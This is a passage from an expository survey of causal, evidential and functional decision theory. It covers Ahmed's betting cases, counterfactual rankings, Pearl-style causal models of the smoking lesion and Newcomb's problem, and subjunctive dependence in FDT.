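A causalist might object that Alice knows she can't win $10 or lose $10, so those outcomes should not count. That would leave a loss of $1 from Bet 1 and a gain of $1 from Bet 2, so she would take Bet 2. Ahmed replies that CDT does count them. If Alice thinks she is equally likely to take either bet, x is 0.5, and Bet 1 scores 4.5. The score is positive only because it includes the $10 prize, which she is certain not to win.

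Ahmed also shows that, in all the worlds a CDT agent considers, one can sort the same payoffs by whether the laws of nature hold:

| | The laws of nature hold | A law of nature fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | loses $1 | wins $10 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is then a bet that a law will fail, and Alice is certain that none will.

The causalist could instead say that nobody chooses freely if determinism is true, so CDT does not apply to Alice. That may not be enough, because Ahmed also describes laws that make it only 80% likely that her act matches a past state. Suppose the probability of some past state Q is 20% given that she takes Bet 1 and 80% given that she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $3 if Q and loses $1 otherwise, and Bet 2 wins $1 if Q and loses $3 otherwise. A CDT agent takes Bet 1 because it is $2 better in each case, but should expect to lose 20 cents on average. Someone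 who takes Bet 2 should expect to gain 20 cents.

Adam Elga, whom McNamara quotes, thinks that causalists are under pressure to accept Bet 1, since Alice has no more influence over P than the player in Newcomb's problem has over the contents of the opaque box. Ahmed thinks Alice's case is more damaging to causalists than Newcomb's problem. Many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor is infallible, but everyone he had asked about Alice, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. In addition, many sensible people believe in determinism, whereas few believe in infallible predictors.

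Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, is not persuaded. If P is the proposition that the past causes Alice to take Bet 2, then P implies that she takes Bet 2. She can therefore make P false by taking Bet 1, so a CDT agent would take Bet 2. The same is true if the bookmaker settles the bet by watching her hand, because the payoff then depends on her hand rather than on the distant past.

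Schwarz finds another problem in the reference to the "actual" laws. One example is a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. On one reading, the proposition can't be false, so betting on it looks safe. On another, it describes this world in full detail and would have been false if you had done anything else. If you bet on it, you would therefore have won by betting against it instead, which makes it look as if a CDT agent should bet against a logical truth. Schwarz thinks the wording of Ahmed's case makes it easy to switch between readings in a similar way.

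To avoid these problems, P should be a long list of possible states of the world in the distant past. Each state on the list is then in effect a prediction that Alice will lower her hand, which makes the case look much like Newcomb's problem. Schwarz has no strong intuition about this version, but it seems better to him for Alice to raise her hand. This is a good reply to the claim that Bet 2 is obviously right, though it means Alice loses a dollar she could have won.

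### Betting on the laws

Schwarz considers Ahmed's other case the real challenge. In the version in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021), a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. The evidence for L is excellent, and she is almost certain that it is true. She must end the paper by endorsing or denying L, and since she cares only about being right, she should clearly endorse it.

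On Lewis's ranking, however, she would do no worse by denying L:

| How things are | If she endorsed L, would she be right? | If she denied L, would she be right? |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | yes | yes |
| L is true and she denies it | no | no |
| L is false whatever she does | no | yes |

In the top row, L and the past determine that she endorses L. The nearest world where she denies it contains a miracle, so L is false there and her denial is correct. In the middle row, the nearest world where she endorses L contains a miracle, so her endorsement is wrong. So whenever she would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it. Under Gibbard and Harper's formula, denying L is therefore at least as good as endorsing it, and strictly better if she gives the bottom row any probability, even if she is 99.9% sure of L.

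This is harder to accept than a loss in Betting on the Past, because no one has tied her payoff to a prediction of her choice. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga says causalists want both to affirm a theory they are confident of and to take both boxes whenever a case has the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. Many existing decision theories can't satisfy both commitments. Fusco (2023) defends CDT against Elga's argument, partly by treating laws as predictors.

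### Changing the past instead

Dorr proposes a different ranking in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016). On this ranking, if you had blinked once more than you did, the laws would still have been true, and history would have been different all the way back. Dorr thinks the difference would typically have been very slight until shortly before the blink. A few particles in the distant past would have been elsewhere, but the dinosaurs would still have died out.

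On this ranking, the laws remain true in the nearest world where the scientist denies L, so if L is true, she should endorse it. Alice should take Bet 2, since P would be true if she lowered her hand and false if she raised it. Dorr's ranking therefore gives the answers Ahmed wanted in both cases.

The problem arises again when someone bets on the details of the past. Gallow (2022) shows this in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* by adapting Ahmed's cases. In one case, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in conditions c. One bet pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise. The other pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. You should obviously take the first bet.

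But on Dorr's ranking, if you take the sensible bet and win $10, you would have won $11 with the foolish one, because the universe would have begun differently. If you take the foolish bet and win $1, you would have won nothing with the sensible one. The foolish bet therefore comes out $1 better in either case, and a CDT agent takes it. Lewis's ranking lets the laws of nature vary instead, so it leads to the same mistake when the bets are about whether a law ever fails.

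Dorr thinks holding the laws fixed matters more, since people devote their lives to discovering laws, not the exact arrangement of atoms long ago. Williamson and Sandgren accept that this may be so in ordinary speech, but think it doesn't help someone who is about to lose money. Schwarz raises another objection with a case in which Alice badly wants P to be true and also enjoys raising her hand. On Dorr's account she should lower it, because then P would have been true. Yet lowering her hand does not bring P about, and only makes her miss a small pleasure. This sounds like the causalist complaint that EDT recommends managing the news.

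### Keeping both fixed

Gallow wants to say that if you had chosen differently, no law would have failed, and also that if you had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same way. Together these claims seem to imply that you would have chosen what you actually chose. Gallow blocks the inference by rejecting the standard rule that if A □→ B and A □→ C are both true, and B and C together guarantee D, then A □→ D is true.

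The rejection comes from evaluating counterfactuals in causal models, which represent the world by variables and equations. Gallow requires the variables in a model to be distinct, so that every combination of their values is possible. A model can therefore contain your choice with either the laws or the initial conditions, but not with both, because together they allow only one choice. In the permitted models, changing the choice doesn't change the other variable, so you would lose a bet against the laws and also a bet against the initial conditions. This semantics has no answer to whether both would have stayed the same.

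In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz lists eleven objections. One is that an agent should accept a bet that the laws hold and another that the universe began in conditions c, yet Gallow's theory gives her no recommendation on a single bet that depends on both. It is hard to see why combining two good bets should have this result.

Another objection is that a vaguer description of the laws can make the past depend on the agent. Suppose the laws contain a constant with two possible values. With the true value, the initial conditions lead to a certain historical event, and you do not bet that the event never happened. With the other value, the event never happens and you make that bet. A model can now contain the initial conditions, the general form of the laws and your bet, because every combination is possible. Changing the bet in this model gives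 the result that if you had bet that the event never happened, you would have won. Gallow therefore seems to need some restriction besides distinctness on which variables a model may contain.

Williamson and Sandgren also want to hold the laws and the past fixed, and they offer two ways for the scientist to endorse L. One is to let the nearest world be an impossible one, where the past and the laws are the same as ours but she does something they rule out. The other is to read her claim as about the laws of our world. In the nearest world where she denies L, a miracle makes L false, but L is still true in our world, so her denial is wrong. On either approach, the columns of her table are "L is true" and "L is false", and she endorses L if she thinks it more likely than not.

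This makes cases like Alice's worse, as they acknowledge. Suppose a bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't, while turning it down costs nothing. If you are 90% sure that you will turn it down, and you hold fixed what you actually do, taking the bet scores 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89, even though everyone who takes it loses $10.

For these cases, Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, modify CDT itself. They argue that a counterfactual can be true and still irrelevant to a choice. If the agent knows that she could reach an outcome only by violating the actual laws, she should ignore it. Let D be the set of dependency hypotheses under which action a would violate the laws. The agent gives those hypotheses no weight when she evaluates a, and scales up the rest:

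U(a) = Σ P(K | not D) · u(a, K), summed over all dependency hypotheses K.

When Alice evaluates Bet 1, she ignores the $10 win, which leaves a loss of $1. When she evaluates Bet 2, she ignores the $10 loss, which leaves a gain of $1. So she takes Bet 2. In the usual Newcomb's problem, the predictor can make mistakes without any law failing, so the agent ignores nothing and takes both boxes.

One aim of the modified theory was to recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it does. A predictor who works from the laws and can't go wrong seems to be a difficult case. The agent would have to ignore both outcomes in which the predictor errs. One box would then be worth $1,000,000 and both boxes $1,000, so she would take one box. This is a reason to reject the modification for anyone who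 thinks two-boxing is right no matter how good the predictor is.

McNamara keeps Gibbard and Harper's formula but lets the ranking vary with context. A salient question must have the same answer in the nearest world as in ours. In Morgenbesser's case the question is how the coin landed, so the coin still lands heads. When the scientist is deciding what to write about L, the question is whether L is true. If L is true, it is still true in the nearest world where she denies it, so she would be wrong to deny it. McNamara's theory also recommends the winning choice in Betting on the Past. The drawback is that similarity no longer comes from a single ranking fixed in advance, and an agent needs some way to tell which questions matter to her choice.

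Schwarz once suggested using impossible worlds himself, but now leans towards thinking that there may be no fact about what Alice or the scientist should do. To evaluate an action, an agent has to suppose that she performs it, and Schwarz suspects that this supposition is undefined in these cases. On that view, CDT does not give wrong advice about the laws, but it gives the scientist no reason to write down what she is almost certain is true.

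## Changing one variable in a causal model

Lewis hoped to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals. People who work with causal models do the reverse. They write down what causes what, then compute the counterfactuals. The approach goes back to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and many decision theorists now use the version that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed.

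A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every causal model like this has a graph, with an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. Here, arrows run from the knob to the gas level, from the gas level to the flame, and from the flame to the meat.

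Suppose someone has connected the gas, turned the knob to high, pressed the igniter and put the meat on. The flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. To find out what would have happened with a low flame, we replace the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1" and recompute everything that depends on the flame. The meat is now 1 × 1 = 1, which is rare. The gas level is still 3. In a real kitchen, a low flame usually means that someone has turned the knob down, but replacing the equation blocks that inference. Pearl calls this operation an intervention and writes it do(Flame = 1).

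### The lesion again

Most models also have to allow for causes that nobody has listed. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives each variable an error term, ε, which stands for everything else that affects it. In the version of the smoking lesion problem where smoking is harmless, the equations are

Lesion := f(ε₁)

Smokes := g(Lesion, ε₂)

Cancer := h(Lesion, ε₃)

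The sign := shows that causation runs from right to left. Once all the error terms have values, the equations determine whether someone has the lesion, whether they smoke and whether they get cancer. Sjölander therefore treats a person as one set of values for the error terms, and a population as a probability distribution over such sets.

The error terms must be statistically independent. If stress caused both smoking and cancer, it would be part of both ε₂ and ε₃, making them correlated. The model would then have to include stress as a variable, with arrows to smoking and cancer.

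To evaluate smoking, delete the second equation and set "Smokes" to yes. The lesion is upstream, so 20% of people still have it. The probability of cancer is

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Setting "Smokes" to no also gives a 14% chance of cancer. If smoking is worth +1 and cancer −100, the expected value is −13 for smoking and −14 for abstaining, so an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) smokes. Conditioning on whether a person smokes, using the same figures, gave a 27.5% chance of cancer for smokers and 7.6% for everyone else.

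In general, the graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, which is the probability of that variable given its direct causes. An intervention drops the factor for the variable that it sets:

A causal model gives the joint probability of its variables as a product, with one factor for each variable's probability given its direct causes. Setting the variable xⱼ to b, written do(xⱼ = b), removes the factor for xⱼ and keeps the others. The resulting distribution is P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(xⱼ = b)) = Π P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ), where the product is over every i except j, and xⱼ = b.

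*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) points out that this formula is defined only for a distribution with a causal graph, which Jeffrey's rule does not need.

Huber shows in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that in models without causal loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities, which links interventions closely to the nearest-possible-world approach. But the two approaches can disagree about counterfactuals inside counterfactuals. The philosopher Rachel Briggs discovered this problem, and Stern (2016) discusses it in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* using Pearl's example of a firing squad. A captain signals, two executioners fire and the prisoner dies, though either shot would have been enough. For Stalnaker and Lewis, supposing that the first executioner fires changes nothing, because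 he did fire. In the causal model, the same supposition deletes the equation that makes him wait for the signal. So in that model, if he fired, the prisoner would have died even if the captain had not signalled. Yet he did fire, and if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have lived. This matters less for choosing between single actions, which rarely requires nested counterfactuals.

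### What would have happened to this person

The 14% is an average over the whole population, so the answer for one person differs if we know something about them. Suppose we want to know whether a smoker who has cancer would have it if she had never smoked. The standard procedure is to update the error terms on everything known about her, delete the equation for smoking, set smoking to no, and recompute. Her cancer depends only on her lesion status and ε₃, and neither would change if she had never smoked, so she would certainly have cancer anyway.

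If we know only that she smokes, there is a 50% chance that she has the lesion, since 160 of the 320 smokers in the table have it. The probability that she would have got cancer if she had abstained is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 27.5%, almost twice P(cancer | do(abstain)), which is 14%.

An agent who has not yet chosen can't update on her choice, but she can update on other things she knows about herself. If she notices the urge to smoke described in the tickle defence, her risk is 30% whether or not she smokes. She may also know that she hates the taste of tobacco, in which case the average person's enjoyment of it is irrelevant to her decision. Sjölander proposes a "personal decision theory" in which agents maximise their estimate of their own counterfactual utility, and defends it by asking how a population would fare if everyone had to follow it.

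### Two graphs for the same data

Now suppose the arrow between smoking and the lesion points the other way, so that smoking causes the lesion and the lesion causes cancer. This graph fits the table of 1,000 people exactly as well as the original, because both imply only that smoking and cancer are unrelated among people with the same lesion status. But in the new graph, an agent who starts smoking raises her chance of a lesion from 5.9% (40 out of 680) to 50% (160 out of 320).

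| | Lesion causes smoking | Smoking causes lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk after do(smoke) | 14% | 27.5% |
| Cancer risk after do(abstain) | 14% | 7.6% |
| Value of smoking | −13 | −26.5 |
| Value of abstaining | −14 | −7.6 |
| CDT's advice | smoke | abstain |

A randomised trial would help the agent decide between the graphs, but more data of the same kind would not. If a coin flip determined who smoked, lesions would become more common among the smokers only if the second graph were right. Learning that people are born with the lesion would also help, because it would rule out the second graph.

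An agent who can't settle the question may have to weigh the two graphs. Stern adapts Lewis's formula for this purpose, replacing his dependency hypotheses with causal hypotheses, each of which pairs a graph with a set of probabilities:

U(a) = Σ P(K) · V(do(a) and K), summed over all causal hypotheses K.

Smoking is better by 1 under the first graph and worse by 18.9 under the second, so the agent should abstain if she gives the second graph a probability above about 5%. Even a causalist who is fairly sure that smoking is harmless might have a good reason not to smoke.

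Leaving out a common cause can have the same effect as reversing an arrow. If someone doesn't know about the lesion and draws a single arrow from smoking to cancer, the model again gives 27.5% and 7.6%, and the agent abstains. The error terms for smoking and cancer are then correlated, which breaks the rules for building the model, but nothing in the figures for smoking and cancer shows this.

A missing cause can also hide a real danger. Stern describes a gene that makes people more likely to smoke and protects them from cancer, while smoking itself causes cancer, so the two effects cancel out. Suppose half the population has the gene, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Among non-smokers, the cancer risk is 5% with the gene and 15% without it, and smoking adds 6 percentage points to anyone's risk. Smokers and non-smokers then both get cancer at a rate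 of 13%. An EDT agent who knows nothing about her own genes smokes. A CDT agent with the correct graph calculates a 16% risk if she smokes and a 10% risk if she doesn't, so she abstains.

The choice of variables also affects the agent's decision. Suppose two brands of cigarette are equally popular, but one is harmless and the other adds 10 percentage points to the risk of cancer. A model with a single variable for smoking adds 5 points, which is wrong for both brands. Under that model, smoking scores 1 − 19 = −18 and abstaining scores −14, so the agent abstains. Under a model that distinguishes the brands, smoking the harmless one scores −13, so she smokes it.

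### Newcomb's problem as a graph

In the usual graph for Newcomb's problem, some fact about the agent, such as her disposition to take one box, causes both her choice and the prediction, which determine the payoff. An intervention deletes the equation for the choice. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, the do-operator keeps a correlation between the act and another variable only if, in the graph, the act causes that correlation. The probability of each prediction therefore stays the same, and the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, as it was under imaging.

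*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also draws the problem with an arrow from the decision to the prediction. This arrow represents a statistical association, not a cause, and setting a variable gives a causal answer only if the graph is causal. Someone who mistook the arrow for a causal one and set the decision would find that the prediction changed with it, and would take one box.

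Whether the choice causes the prediction depends on how the predictor works, which most statements of the problem don't specify. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) considers two mechanisms. In one, the predictor sorts people into categories, such as people with a college education and high blood pressure, and usually predicts whatever most people in that category have done before. Neal argues that someone with enough money and few ethical scruples could build this predictor today, and that it could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices, though far from perfect. With this predictor, the agent's category is a cause of the prediction but her present reasoning is not, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

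A conflict with EDT arises only if the agent cannot work out the prediction from her category. Neal criticises a story by other philosophers in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her fellow students scoff at anyone who takes one box. Before she chooses, she can infer that the opaque box is empty, so taking both boxes is also the right choice under EDT.

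Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in detail. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that a mind is whatever does the right processing, the simulation is conscious and can't tell that it is a simulation. So a deliberating agent doesn't know whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, her choice causes the prediction. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and cares only about how much the real participant wins. One-boxing then has a 50% chance of putting $1,000,000 in the box, and two-boxing has a 50% chance of gaining $1,000, so one-boxing is better by an expected $499,500. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing without any change to the theory. The argument requires a simulated agent who faces a choice, and a predictor that used a shortcut instead of a full simulation would not create such an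 agent.

### The twins

Soares and Fallenstein draw the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with one arrow from each twin's action to the payoff and none between the actions. Let p be the probability that the other twin cooperates. Setting the agent's own action leaves p alone, so

U(cooperate) = 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

U(defect) = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

A CDT agent and its twin both defect whatever p is, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have gotten if both had cooperated.

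This graph implies that the two actions are statistically independent, which is false of identical twins. Adding their shared program as a common cause corrects this but doesn't change the answer, because the intervention cuts the arrow from the program to the agent's action but not the one to the twin's. In the resulting model, one twin can defect while the other cooperates, even though both run the same program on the same input. Soares and Fallenstein object that this combination is logically impossible, and that causal graphs leave out such logical constraints.

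They grant that CDT is right about a closely related case. Someone who can rewrite one twin's code after the copying but before the twins act should make that twin defect, since the change won't affect what the other twin does. But a programmer writing the code that both twins will run should not make them defect. The dispute is over which of these situations an agent is in when it deliberates. Many causalists accept defection even against a perfect copy. Neal also thinks defection is right in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he compares to a version of Newcomb's problem without a personal predictor.

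### Finding the action in a physical model

Every graph so far has had a variable for the action and an equation to delete. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an accurate description of an artificial agent would not have a single variable for its action. It would describe transistors, or even smaller parts, many of which together would produce the action. Somebody has to decide which parts count as the action, and this becomes difficult if, for example, the agent spreads itself across several machines.

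A causal model that ignores an agent's transistors and represents its action as a single variable can miss some of the action's consequences. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat, and for which some actions take more computation than others. Suppose a robot can choose a simple route or a complicated one, and working out the complicated route would melt its processor. The computation causes both the choice of route and the heat. If the robot evaluates the complicated route by deleting the equation for its action, the computation and the heat stay the same in the model, so the robot judges both routes equally safe.

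The robot needs a model in which the computation changes along with the action. Soares and Fallenstein think some graphical model could probably handle this, but that it isn't obvious how. Adding an arrow from the action to the heat would give the right answer in this case, but the arrow would be false, because the robot's thinking produces the heat, not its driving. This fix would also require someone to know in advance which side effects of thinking matter.

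Even a simple graph can leave open which variable the agent should set. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses mechanised graphs, which include a variable for the agent's decision rule. How a predictor makes its prediction can depend on that rule. Setting the decision then leaves the prediction unchanged, while setting the rule can change it.

### Is a choice an intervention?

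In an experiment, someone outside the system sets the variable, for instance by flipping a coin to decide who gets a drug. A person who chooses to smoke is part of the system, and a brain lesion may have influenced her choice, so it isn't obvious that she should think of that choice as setting the variable from outside.

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek proposed that this question lies behind much of the dispute between EDT and CDT. They add a variable *I*, the act of intervening to smoke, which directly causes smoking and has no causes in the model. The Causal Markov Condition, the main axiom of causal graphs, requires every variable to be independent of whatever it does not cause, given its direct causes, so *I* is independent of the lesion. An agent who applies Jeffrey's rule to *I* calculates a 14% risk of cancer and smokes, while an agent who applies it to the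 fact that she smokes calculates 27.5% and abstains. On this account, both agents follow the same rule but disagree about whether the action is an intervention.

Pearl holds that agents should always regard themselves as intervening. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, revisits this proposal and extends it to stranger decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers. Stern thinks that whether agents should regard themselves this way depends on the case. For example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a Halloween zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but she has no reason to expect fatigue if she colours her skin. Her iron level does not cause her decision, so the decision is an intervention.

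If a predictor could not possibly be wrong, the agent is not intervening when she decides. An intervention would set her action independently of the causes the predictor relies on, so the action and the prediction would sometimes differ. Stern thinks that she still has a decision to make, because she doesn't yet know what she will do, and that she should take one box. The same goes for a predictor who errs 5% of the time by pure chance, with no hidden cause. In that case, one box is worth $950,000 on average and both are worth $51,000. If the errors come only from changes in air pressure, she does not control those changes either.

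An agent might be unsure whether she is intervening. Stern averages the two calculations and finds that, with a 95% accurate predictor, she should take both boxes only if she is more than 899/900 sure that she is intervening. But a single probability is too crude. Suppose an obsession with Halloween makes children colour their skin and also gets them ostracised. Moriah's decision may well come from such an obsession, though not from an iron deficiency. Her choice can therefore be an intervention with respect to fatigue but not with respect to her popularity.

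Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that choices often fail to be interventions even when the predictor makes mistakes. The predictor may have an imperfect view of causes that fully determine what the agent does, which leaves no outside cause to serve as the intervention variable I. Robots are normally in this situation, and they still have to make decisions. In other cases there is an outside cause, but the agent does not control it. For example, if random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her take one box, those fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense.

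Even a real intervention can be misleading evidence. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* describes a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because the low weight is then less likely to come from a dangerous genetic condition. Smoking doesn't remove that condition. But since she knows the baby will be underweight, and either smoking or the condition could be the cause, deciding to smoke is evidence that the baby doesn't have the condition. Jeffrey's rule can then favour smoking even if she treats her choice as an intervention.

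Uncertainty about the model causes a similar problem. Schwarz imagines an agent who gives equal credence to two hypotheses. Under the first, she has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of getting cancer. Under the second, both chances are 10%. Intervening and getting cancer are independent under each hypothesis. But if she intervenes, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, and her probability of cancer rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). She may then decide not to smoke because of a correlation that she knows is not causal.

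Stern's formula avoids this by weighting each causal hypothesis by its probability before the act, which gives 0.5 for either choice. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern explores another solution, which keeps Glymour and Meek's rule but requires all the options in a genuine choice to have equal chances just before the agent chooses. Both of Schwarz's hypotheses would then give the agent's intervention the same chance, so it would not be evidence for either. Stern leaves open whether to accept this condition, which seems demanding for anyone with a settled character.

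Schwarz accepts Stern's formula but thinks it makes interventions unnecessary. In the lesion case, the agent can use one hypothesis in which she has the lesion and another in which she does not. Smoking does not change her risk within either hypothesis, so averaging over the two gives a 14% risk whether or not she smokes. She reaches this result by conditioning on her act, without deleting any equations. This approach is close to Lewis's theory, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. It also works for agents whose choices have causes inside the model, if they can tell which facts their choice does not affect.

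## Varying the output of the agent's algorithm

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent supposes that its decision algorithm returns a different answer, and it changes the answer everywhere the algorithm runs. It doesn't suppose that its body moves differently while its program stays the same. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, FDT therefore excludes the case where one twin cooperates while the other defects, which a causal model allows.

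### Where the idea came from

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described the choice from the position of a computer program with source code S. Its input X is a string that records all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return some string. Dai considered what happens if S returns Y on input X instead of some other string Z. Every program that calls S with X receives Y. If another subroutine always gives the same output as S, programs that call it with X receive Y too. And if the physical world is a kind of program with S running inside it, the choice of Y affects every place where S runs on X.

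S can't be certain of all these consequences, because it doesn't know every mathematical truth. Dai assumed S has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for estimating them, and left open how it would work. Dai's proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky was working on a related proposal, timeless decision theory, which he wrote up in 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares list both among the forerunners of FDT.

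The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached a similar view from causal graphs. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, explains it with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, which he thinks makes the point better than Newcomb's problem does. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. You get the money if a brain scan at midnight detects the intention, whether or not you then drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't intend at midnight to drink it.

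Spohn adds a variable for the decision, separate from the action. If you decide firmly before midnight to drink, your decision causes both the scan result and the drinking, so deciding to drink is clearly worthwhile. Newcomb's problem can have the same structure, with the decision as a common cause of the act and the prediction. Spohn's graph has only ordinary causal arrows, so he presents this as a causal argument for taking one box. He would still smoke in the lesion problem, because the common cause there is a gene, not the decision.

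The difficulty is that the agent in Newcomb's problem seems to decide after the predictor has left. Spohn replies that a rational agent may have been committed to taking one box all along, and discovers this by deliberating. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. FDT avoids the problem by replacing the decision, which happens at a particular time, with a timeless mathematical function.

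### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two calculators work out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too, although neither affects the other. They need not even have a common cause, since they could be on opposite sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes the results as identical for logical rather than causal reasons.

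Two things can match without one subjunctively depending on the other. If two calculators both happen to be pink, the second would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in place of the first. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down whatever a calculator shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else.

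To use FDT, an agent needs a graph like those in causal models, with one more kind of variable. Let x be what the agent has observed, and F(x) the output of its decision function on x. Arrows run from F(x) to everything that depends on this output: the agent's own action, its twin's action, and any prediction based on a good model of the agent. For each action a, the agent sets F(x) to a, recomputes everything downstream and leaves the rest alone. It then picks the action with the highest value of

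U(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

CDT uses do(a) in the same place. The new variable stands for the result of the calculation the agent is carrying out, but this causes no problem because the agent can include the variable without knowing its value.

A more serious problem is that F(x) can logically have only one value. If the function returns "one box" on a certain input, then supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any mathematical statement and works out what would be the case if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so they require the graph as an input. FDT therefore assumes a method for logical counterfactuals without supplying one. In simple problems, people can draw a plausible graph by hand.

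### Predictors, twins and imperfect copies

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F(x) to the agent's choice and to the prediction. Setting F(x) to "one box" makes the agent take one box and makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full. Setting it to "two boxes" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be empty. The expected values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as under EDT, so the agent takes one box.

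An FDT agent who follows this reasoning becomes almost sure that the box is full, but that doesn't give her a reason to take both boxes, because her confidence depends on her algorithm returning "one box". When she considers taking both, she supposes that it returns something else, in which case the box is probably empty. She can reason this way without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past.

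FDT and EDT disagree about the smoking lesion. The lesion does not compute anything about what the agent will decide, so no arrow runs from F(x) to the lesion. As under CDT, the agent's risk of cancer is the same whether she smokes or abstains. An FDT agent therefore smokes, although she takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, setting F(x) to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate, which gives the agent a payoff of 2. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which gives the agent 1. The calculation doesn't include the payoffs of 3 and 0, because they require the twins to choose differently.

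Few agents ever meet a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to match the agent's action 90% of the time and do the opposite the rest of the time. If the figure is 80%, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is still better, and would be for any figure above 75%. But under FDT it also matters why the opponent matches the agent:

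| Opponent | Cooperate | Defect | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's algorithm, but a fault reverses the answer 20% of the time | 1.6 | 1.4 | cooperate |
| Is a copy with probability 80%, otherwise a stranger who defects | 1.6 | 1.0 | cooperate |
| Has matched the agent 80% of the time, but computes something unrelated | 2p | 2p + 1 | defect |

In the last row, p is the probability that the opponent cooperates, which does not change with F(x). An EDT agent that expects the 80% match to continue whichever action it takes would cooperate in that case too. So "80% similar" does not specify an FDT problem unless we also specify which part of the similarity comes from a shared computation.

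### Before and after the copying

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that someone will copy it on Tuesday, and that it will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy on Wednesday. On Monday it can still rewrite its own code, which is a cause of both players' actions. CDT therefore recommends that the agent make itself cooperate with its copy, because it can then expect a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

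If the agent hears about the game only on Tuesday evening, after the copying, a rewrite affects only its own action. Defecting then beats cooperating by 1, whatever the copy does, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone and defecting. With the same payoffs and the same opponent, whether the agent abandons CDT therefore depends on when it hears about the game. Even the Monday rewrite gives the agent a reason to cooperate only with copies made afterwards, not with one made the week before.

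Yudkowsky used a similar offer to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A CDT agent would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, however early the offer came, because that would not protect her from cancer. So the two problems differ in a way that affects a CDT agent's decisions in advance but not at the moment of choice. Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct decision theory should not advise agents to stop using it.

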